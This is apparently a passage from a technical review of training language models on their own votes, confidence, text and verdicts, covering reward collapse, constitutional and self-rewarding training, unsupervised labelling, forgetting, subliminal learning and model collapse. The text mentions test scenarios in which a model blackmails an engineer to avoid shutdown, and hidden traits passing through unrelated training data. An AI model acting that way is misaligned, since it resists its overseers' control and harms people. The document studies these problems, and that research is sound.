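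A majority-vote reward can also produce answers that have nothing to do with the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that had trained on science questions for 846 steps. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Since all its attempts at each question agreed, both answers earned the full reward. Training did more here than sharpen the model's original preferences, because 0 was surely not its most likely answer to both questions at the start.

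To see how training affects a single question, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, using the low-perplexity reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its original greedy answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. For the two problems that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually right even though the greedy answer was wrong. This can happen when greedy decoding misses the most probable solution.

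### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

He and colleagues found that training on one problem can improve a model's accuracy on others even when the rewards are mostly wrong, which is surprising if training mostly reinforces the model's first answer to a problem. They trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. These were the two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were especially likely to benefit from sharpening. The result shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, not that a model learns mathematics from wrong answers.

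Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this spread by noting that training adds up the changes computed from every problem in a batch and applies the total to weights that all the problems share. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so one wrong vote has little effect, even on its own problem.

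The combined effect of the errors depends on whether they push in the same direction. If 256 errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about 16 times as large as one error, because √256 = 16, whereas the same useful change contributed by 256 problems adds up to 256 times the change from one problem.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the update produced by various rewards with the direction produced by using true answers. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, corrected for sampling noise. This correction can push estimates slightly above 1.

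| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Match with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, some scores flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, some scores flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Response length | – | −0.42 |

Flipping a fifth of the scores at random left the direction of training unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones changed it drastically. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips on all five models tested. Self-certainty did worse because it gives confident-sounding responses higher scores on every problem, so its errors add up. A reward that consistently favours one kind of response can therefore do more damage than one that makes frequent but unrelated mistakes.

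Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on majority votes. On 66 hard test problems, the original model's majority answer was wrong. After training, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Across all 500 test problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. So the early equality that He and colleagues observed doesn't hold for every measure.

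Most of these training experiments used Qwen models, which Wilson and colleagues note can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. Some of the early gain may come from something other than the votes, such as learning to present answers properly.

### Why more training problems make collapse likelier

He and colleagues found that larger datasets made a model more prone to collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same with all three random seeds.

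Training on small datasets did not lower accuracy, even when the votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems where a wrong answer had clearly won a vote of 64 samples. After 100 training steps, the model's majority answers to these problems were all still wrong, but its accuracy on two sets of contest problems had improved. The researchers also tried test-time training, in which a model adapts to the questions it has to answer. They trained the model on the 40 problems of one contest, without using the answers, and its accuracy rose and then held steady on both that contest and another.

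He and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so few problems memorises its answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes a more precise explanation based on a race between two processes. As the model trains on a problem, it becomes more confident in the answer it already favours. Training also strengthens any tendency shared across all problems, such as a tendency to answer 0. Once the model is confident in its answer to each problem, the shared tendency can no longer change those answers. With more training problems, each one comes up less often and its answer takes longer to settle, while every update can strengthen the shared tendency.

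Ding turns this into a mathematical model with N problems and two possible answers, + and −. The model's preference on problem i, expressed as a logit, is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. If p is the probability of + on one problem, a majority vote of three samples changes its logit at an average rate of

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

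This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the favourite answer always gains. The rate is greatest when the favourite has a probability of about 79%, where F is 0.096. Below that probability, a small push towards one answer makes the next push larger. If half the problems start out favouring + and half favouring −, their pushes on v cancel at first, but a slight imbalance from random sampling can grow until every problem has the same answer.

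Collapse becomes likely when the number of problems exceeds roughly

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²·ln(0.096/F₀))

where δ is the size of the random imbalance and F₀ is the rate F at the start of training. The formula is approximate, and in Ding's simulations a numerator of about 2.6 fits best, somewhat less than ln(1/δ) itself. With λ = 0.1 and an initial favourite at 62%, F₀ is 0.058 and the threshold comes to about 500 problems, close to the 536 that Ding found by simulation. If the favourite starts at 73%, the threshold rises to about 4,500, and above 79% this model predicts no collapse at all. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to a quarter. In simulated runs that collapsed, the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

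The figure of 500 is near the range where He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but this does not confirm the theory, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 freely and nobody has measured it in their model. Ding tested the theory on a small neural network that decided whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. A version designed to cancel any common tendency never collapsed, but it did collapse when the tendency was put back. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The numerical predictions were less successful. They were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one network with almost no predicted risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

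The finding by Wilson and colleagues that errors cancel across many problems may be compatible with the theory, because they studied only single updates and short runs. Even there, the errors accumulated slightly faster over nine training steps than random ones would have, so they were not entirely unrelated. A small common component like this could be harmless for 20 steps but dominate after 1,000. Researchers have proposed reward designs to stop it growing, such as a bonus for varied answers.

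### When confidence tracks correctness

A model's own likelihood is a good guide when the model gives right answers a higher probability than wrong answers to the same question. A link between confidence and correctness across different questions doesn't establish this. Huang and colleagues found that right responses tended to have higher likelihoods than wrong ones for every model and task they examined, but this comparison combined responses to different questions. Models answer easy questions correctly more often, and probably more predictably, so the link could appear even if likelihood were useless for choosing between two answers to one question. Their best-of-50 results are better evidence because they come from choosing among responses to the same question.

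For each of Qwen's answers, Bahuguna measured the margin between the log-probability of the letter it chose and that of the most probable alternative. Across all questions, right answers had a large margin slightly more often than wrong ones, by 5.9 percentage points. Among answers to the same question, there was no clear difference between right and wrong ones. Even answers that disagreed with the majority typically had a margin of at least 20 nats, which makes the chosen letter hundreds of millions of times as probable as any other. By the time a model writes the letter, its reasoning has already settled the choice, so the margin is almost no help in judging whether the reasoning is sound.

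Strong agreement was also an unreliable sign of a correct answer. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least. These are small models answering very hard questions, and agreement should be a better sign when a model knows the subject. But a developer can only find out whether it is by checking some questions with known answers.

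The starting model also affects how long confidence training remains useful. He and colleagues found that reward accuracy was almost zero by step 200 for the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a version that had already learned from examples of reasoning. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The researchers propose using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that point gained more, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. The test needs known answers, because measuring reward accuracy means comparing the votes with the right answers. He and colleagues describe it as needing none, which is true only of the training.

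## Training for alignment on a model's own text and verdicts

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by telling the truth and refusing dangerous requests. Developers rarely have a set of correct answers for good behaviour, so they often have a model write the training examples, judge them, or both. Whether to train on a model's own text and whether to trust its verdicts as labels are separate questions, and so far the case for using the text is considerably stronger.

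### What the model supplies

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft in light of a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers use these choices to train a preference model, which predicts the answer the language model would pick, and they use its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

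Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, use one model as both writer and judge. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them against written criteria. Training with DPO then makes the best-scoring answer more probable relative to the worst. The updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

Self-play fine-tuning, also from 2024, has no judge. It starts from prompts that already have human answers, and the model writes a competing answer to each. If h is the human answer, s the model's own, π₀ the model at the start of the round and λ a constant, training increases

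λ·[log(π(h)/π₀(h)) − log(π(s)/π₀(s))]

The training makes the human answer more probable relative to the model's. In principle, it stops when the model's distribution matches the human one, at which point the likelihood gap also disappears.

| Method | The model supplies | People supply | Where the model's bias can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Drafts, criticisms, revisions, choices between answers | Principles, comparisons for helpfulness | Faults it overlooks in drafts, and its choices |
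| Self-rewarding models | Answers and scores | Starting examples and criteria | Scores, which also shape the next round's judge |
| Self-play fine-tuning | Losing answers | Winning answers | Not through verdicts, since the human answer always wins |

A model's favouritism towards its own text matters less in this kind of training than when it compares its answers with another model's. The model usually wrote both answers, so an equal bonus for each cancels out, as in self-refinement. A preference for predictable text would not cancel out, because the more predictable of two equally good answers would tend to win, and training would then make that kind of answer even more predictable. It is unclear how strong this preference is in current judges, because the best experiments on perplexity and ratings used older models or retrievers.

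### Model-written training data since 2025

Anthropic's more recent alignment training uses model-written documents and stories as well as answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced misbehaviour in fictional tests where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. A pretrained model wrote stories about AIs that behave well, and language models wrote documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. People set the direction of this training through the constitution, although *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

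Claude Sonnet 4 wrote another set of conversations, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. It drafted the user's question, reviewed it, and answered it under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on different data.

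| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, kept if a judge model approved the AI's action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, written under extra instructions about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

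Filtering by a model's verdict helped only a little, and filtering by the preference model's score did worse. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging the right behaviour in these situations. Most of the improvement came from better text. Rewriting also involves judgment, but Claude could refer to the constitution as it rewrote, so it was not relying only on its own judgment.

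In another experiment, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In similar runs, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. However, the experiments don't compare model-written text with equally good human text, so they show that a model's text can be useful but not whether it is better than human text.

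### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. In each round, the model writes n pairs of responses and trains to favour the more probable one in each pair. The reward is a response's log-likelihood under the current model, so the theory describes sharpening over several rounds. Real self-rewarding systems usually use a written verdict instead.

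The theory depends on how confident the model is in its favourite response, y*, the most probable one for a given prompt. The condition number κ₀ is the average of 1/π₀(y*) over prompts, where π₀ is the starting model. If the favourite has a probability of 1% on every prompt, κ₀ is 100. For long responses it can be enormous. A favourite with 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, gives a κ₀ of about 1.4 billion. In the hardest cases, a single round leaves the favourite with a probability of one half or less on a share of prompts of at least roughly

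√(κ₀·log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, at most about

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are positive, training can reach the ideal model, and the penalty for moving away from the previous model is weak. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, because the second term in the brackets shrinks with every round.

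Their definitions weaken that conclusion. Because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays constant, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. In the 1% example with n = 10,000, the bracketed expression is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, but never falls below 10.

More importantly, the guarantee covers the model's confidence in its favourite response, not whether that response is good. In the earlier majority-vote example, training raised the probability of a wrong answer from 45% to 94%, which counts as an improvement by the theorem's measure.

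### Labels that predict one another

A model's judgments may be more reliable if they have to fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use this idea to label data without any human answers. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels D that maximises

U(D) = α·Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

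The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well a pretrained model predicts each label yᵢ from the others, and α sets its weight. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless and the other about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. If the model has some grasp of harmlessness, the labelling that favours both honesty and correct code will be the most predictable.

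Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises and may keep it even if U falls, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

The table gives the test accuracy of Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

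| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

ICM was about 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. Its labels also worked better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. This may be because ICM's mistakes fall on cases where the model is uncertain, while random mistakes also contradict the model's judgement on easy cases.

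Wen and colleagues then trained a chat assistant by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs of answers that the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled. *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a post announcing the work in June 2025, reported that this assistant outperformed one trained with human labels. The later version of the paper says that the two scored about the same on average, with the assistant trained on the model's labels ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the result doesn't show which one people would prefer.

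*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, debate between models and several related methods all maximise roughly the same quantity, the joint likelihood of a model's answers. It proves that this works when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. This condition is demanding because developers most need such methods where nobody can check whether it holds.

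### When the most coherent idea is wrong

ICM can find only ideas that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance at guessing which poems should win. More worryingly, it might find a different idea from the intended one and label everything accordingly.

Suppose a model has to label 100 political statements as true or false. If the labels follow the facts, the model gives each one a probability of 0.7 when it sees the others. If they follow the speaker's politics, that probability is 0.9. Mutual predictability, the sum of the logs of these probabilities, is 100·log 0.7, or about −36, for the factual labels and 100·log 0.9, or about −11, for the political ones. If neither set contains contradictions, a search for the highest score would choose the political labels.

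In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in a set of fact-checked political statements. They asked for factual correctness, but almost every method they tried gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. When they added a misleading feature to mathematics problems by saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation, presumably a less salient feature, usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

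Canavan and colleagues tested a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, in which the model's predictions from one round serve as examples in the next prompt. ICM itself might do somewhat better or worse. Human labels for easier questions did not reliably solve the problem either, so it isn't limited to self-labelling. Most methods also did poorly at finding malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones, and their confidence was about as high on political values as on mathematics.

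It is also unclear how much ICM adds. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that they could not reproduce its results on two datasets with the published code. On the task of choosing the better answer, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without correct labels would not know when to stop. They also point out that the rule against contradictions may have leaked some of the right answers in the misconceptions task.

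*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that much simpler methods came close to ICM's reported results. These included putting examples with random labels in the prompt and removing contradictions from the model's first guesses. Combining such steps closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. But when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels gained roughly another 10 percentage points, while those trained on their own labels gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. This is probably because a small training set mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while a large one can add new ones.

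### A tournament of moral arguments

Moral questions are a harder test of self-judgment because people disagree about the answers. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas, using the model itself as the judge. They hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model a better judge.

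The dilemmas came from four classic works of literature. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties and translated them into logic. A program then confirmed for 156 of them that a character could fulfil either duty but not both. The model being trained argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, including utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers from each viewpoint. It then compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order. Answers that won more often earned a higher reward, and answers longer than the others were penalised.

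Before training, the researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. When it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time, almost as often as a much larger Gemma model (80.4%). But it gave no consistent verdict on a third of the pairs, compared with about a tenth for the larger model.

Training changed how the model behaved on new moral questions.

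| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides of the same conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its moral judgment did not improve. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that consistent verdicts are not necessarily valid. A model can reach the same verdict in either order because it has weighed the dilemma well, or because it accepts the same doubtful premise both times. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict adopts the easiest premise, the one in the user's message.

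The judge rewarded words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature measured, and the model came to use them much more often. It used words such as "because" and "though" less often. The change was similar under all five viewpoints, and answers from Kant's point of view even used less Kantian vocabulary than before. The model also became a less consistent judge, leaving 47.3% of the human-written pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%.

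Self-preference could have contributed, since the judge may have favoured answers that sounded familiar. The researchers mention this possibility but can't test it, because they didn't train a version of the model with a separate judge. Another judge with the same preference for firm language might have produced the same result. The study also covers only one size of model, with one training run for each design, and nobody rated the arguments the model wrote after training.

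### Why a model's own text causes less forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on text that the model finds predictable seems to cause less of it. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 algebra problems with either human answers or GPT-4's. With human answers, its accuracy rose from 18.5% to 20.6% on algebra but fell from 41.3% to 26.4% on school word problems. With GPT-4's answers, its accuracy rose to 30.2% on algebra and 55.3% on word problems.

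Although GPT-4 is a different model, its answers had much lower perplexity for Mistral than the human ones did. They were also more detailed, but detail can't fully explain the benefit, because longer step-by-step answers by GPT-4 raised algebra accuracy only to 23.9%. The benefit was less consistent for Llama 2, which did about equally well on word problems after training on either set of algebra answers.

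A short calculation shows why predictable text changes a model less. When a model with probabilities q trains on a token x, the update pushes the logit of each word v by an amount proportional to

1 − q(v) if v is x, and −q(v) if it isn't

A token with a probability of 0.95 therefore gets a push of only 0.05, while a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. If the training text comes from a distribution r, the average push on the logit of v is

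r(v) − q(v)

In the example "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. Training on text by people who used the four words equally often would push the logit for "all" by 0.25 − 0.44, or −0.19, on average. Training on text the model itself wrote at temperature 1 would give an average push of zero, apart from chance variation in the sample. Sampling at a lower temperature, or keeping only some of the answers, makes the average push nonzero. What a model learns from its own text therefore depends heavily on how that text is selected, and a bad verdict can turn harmless text into harmful training data.

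Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested whether predictability or authorship matters. They had Llama 3 8B write up to 32 answers to each training problem and kept those that agreed with the known solution. In another version, they trained the model on the human answers but ignored every token it gave a probability below 0.4, about a fifth to a quarter of the total. The table shows the relative change in accuracy after training on programming problems.

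| Training answers | Average perplexity | Programming | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.83 | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| Human, rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| The model's own | 1.16 | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Human, ignoring surprising tokens | – | +3.2% | −0.2% |

Ignoring the surprising tokens prevented almost all the forgetting, even though people wrote all the text. This is good evidence that predictability, rather than authorship, protects the model's other skills. But the method also removes the parts of human text from which the model could learn the most, and the model's own answers had passed an outside check that isn't possible for most alignment data. The small improvements on programming suggest that Llama learned little from either version.

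Newer methods are meant to add information while keeping the text close to what the model would write. In on-policy self-distillation, the current model writes an answer, and a copy that is also given feedback or a solution acts as its teacher. The model learns to match the copy's probabilities at each token of the model's answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this taught programming better, and with less forgetting, than fine-tuning on successful answers the teacher had written in advance. Those answers also came from a copy of the model, but the copy had information the model would not normally have, which probably made them less predictable to the model.

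*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) develops a theory of why on-policy self-distillation causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) tries to avoid the extra forgetting by resampling existing training answers to bring them closer to the model's own distribution. However, *CUSE* (2026) cites evidence that self-distillation from a teacher with access to extra information can suppress self-correction in long reasoning. A teacher that is given the solution has little need to correct itself with phrases such as "Wait", so the student may stop correcting itself too.

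### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training text can have low perplexity and still be unsafe. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a "student" model on the lists without the instruction about cats. After training, the student named cats as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, as they do when a model trains on its own text.

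How widely this applies is still uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper way to fine-tune a model. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, α is a scaling constant and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. The table shows how often a Qwen student model named wolves after training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the student named them 8.9% of the time.

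| LoRA rank | Same opening instructions as in training | No opening instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The preference mostly disappeared when the opening instructions changed, even though they only identified the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. It also disappeared when the researchers updated all the weights. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact, although they note that earlier experiments using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, produced strong and consistent effects.

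Calling subliminal learning fragile may be too reassuring. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree that the effect is usually absent when all the weights can change freely. But they produced it with explicit penalties as well as with LoRA, and more training data made it stronger. Developers use LoRA and similar restrictions partly because they reduce forgetting, so the settings that protect a model's existing skills may also help it absorb hidden traits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found strong transfer of a preference for cats in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

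A model that trains on its own ordinary text already has any traits that text might carry. The risk of passing on an unwanted trait is greater when the writer and learner share a base model but the writer has special instructions or a fault from its earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used such a difference when they had Claude write under extra instructions about ethics, then removed the instructions before training. The careful reasoning was visible in the text, but an unwanted trait might not be, so developers need to examine the model that wrote the text as well as the text itself.

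## Model collapse: what repeated training on model output destroys

Repeated training on model output can damage a model even when nothing scores or selects the text. Each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's writing, and later generations can't recover what the sample missed. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses rare content. In the late stage, its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. (The collapse that majority-vote and confidence rewards can cause is a different process with the same name.)

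### How rare items disappear

Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences in a collection mentions a certain village. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them mentions the village is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the next model gives the village a probability of zero, and so does every later one. The village might instead turn up two or three times by luck, which raises its share. Averaged over many runs, the share stays at one in 1,000. But because later models can lose a gain and can't recover a lost village, the chance that the village has gone rises to 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

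Common items can disappear in the same way, but much more slowly. If each generation draws M samples, the chance that two random items differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each generation. With 1,000 samples, that chance halves in about 700 generations. Eventually only one item remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of a particular item being the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

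A language model doesn't copy frequencies this literally. It might still produce the village's name from familiar syllables, but it couldn't recover the village's location. Shumailov and colleagues also describe two sources of error that would remain even with unlimited samples. A network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the network.

### How low-temperature sampling speeds up the loss

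The village disappears by chance, but sampling at a low temperature removes less common content systematically. Suppose people use two equally good phrasings 60% and 40% of the time, and each model writes at a temperature of 0.7. If p is a phrasing's share in one generation, its share in the next is

p^(1/0.7) / (p^(1/0.7) + (1 − p)^(1/0.7))

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, extended to any number of items, to model repeated training mathematically. Applying the formula five times gives the following.

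| Generation | Common phrasing | Less common phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% |

This calculation assumes unlimited samples, so chance doesn't affect the result. At a temperature of 1 the split would stay at 60/40, and above 1 it would move towards 50/50.

The narrowing in this loop also creates a likelihood gap, rather than resulting from one. At temperature 1, the gap is zero for a model that has learned the 60/40 split exactly and 0.77 nats for one trained on the 92/8 data.

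### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a pretrained Meta model with only 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its average perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this output, which was as large as the original dataset. They continued to a ninth generation and ran each experiment five times.

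In one version, the researchers trained only the first model on the original text. In the other, they also included a random 10% of that text in each later generation's training data. Performance fell in both, but only slightly in the version with 10%.

The size of the loss without original data is unclear. Shumailov and colleagues describe it as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which can't mean a rise from 20 to 28 if the first model's perplexity was 34. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined a graph in an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper and estimated that the final perplexity was 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They also note that perplexity rose, fell slightly and then levelled off.

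The deterioration was more obvious in the text itself. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant account of church architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

When researchers scored each generation's text with the first model, more and more of it had low perplexity, which means that repeated training had made the output more predictable overall. It had also added new errors, since later generations produced some text that the first model would almost never have written.

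Lost samples can't account for all of this, because the models generated text with beam search, which favours probable and repetitive text. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition was the cause by penalising it, and perplexity roughly doubled. But a strong repetition penalty pushes a model towards unlikely words, so this test doesn't show what would have happened with ordinary sampling at temperature 1. Models in every generation also continued passages of real Wikipedia text, which probably kept their output closer to the original than unprompted writing would have been.

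### Replacing old data or adding to it

In most early experiments, researchers discarded each generation's training data before training the next model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch, either on that collection alone or on that collection combined with all the earlier data.

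When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on test stories rose with every generation, and it rose faster when the models wrote at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. By the eighth generation, a 125-million-parameter model was producing phrases such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated instead, the loss stayed level or fell. Some of that improvement may have come from the extra training steps that came with a larger collection. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment doesn't test whether repeated training preserves human writing, only whether it preserves the starting data.

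Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each generation produces T data points with d input variables and random noise of variance σ². If each new dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error:

error after n generations = n·σ²d/(T − d − 1)

If the data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the collection when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted line by only 1/i as much, and the squared error it adds shrinks to 1/i²:

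error after n generations = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)·σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a case in which each generation replaces the old data with a new set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which increases without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

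| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More machine-written data is thus not enough by itself to prevent collapse. The language models' performance also still fell when the replacement sets grew, though more slowly than when the sets stayed the same size.

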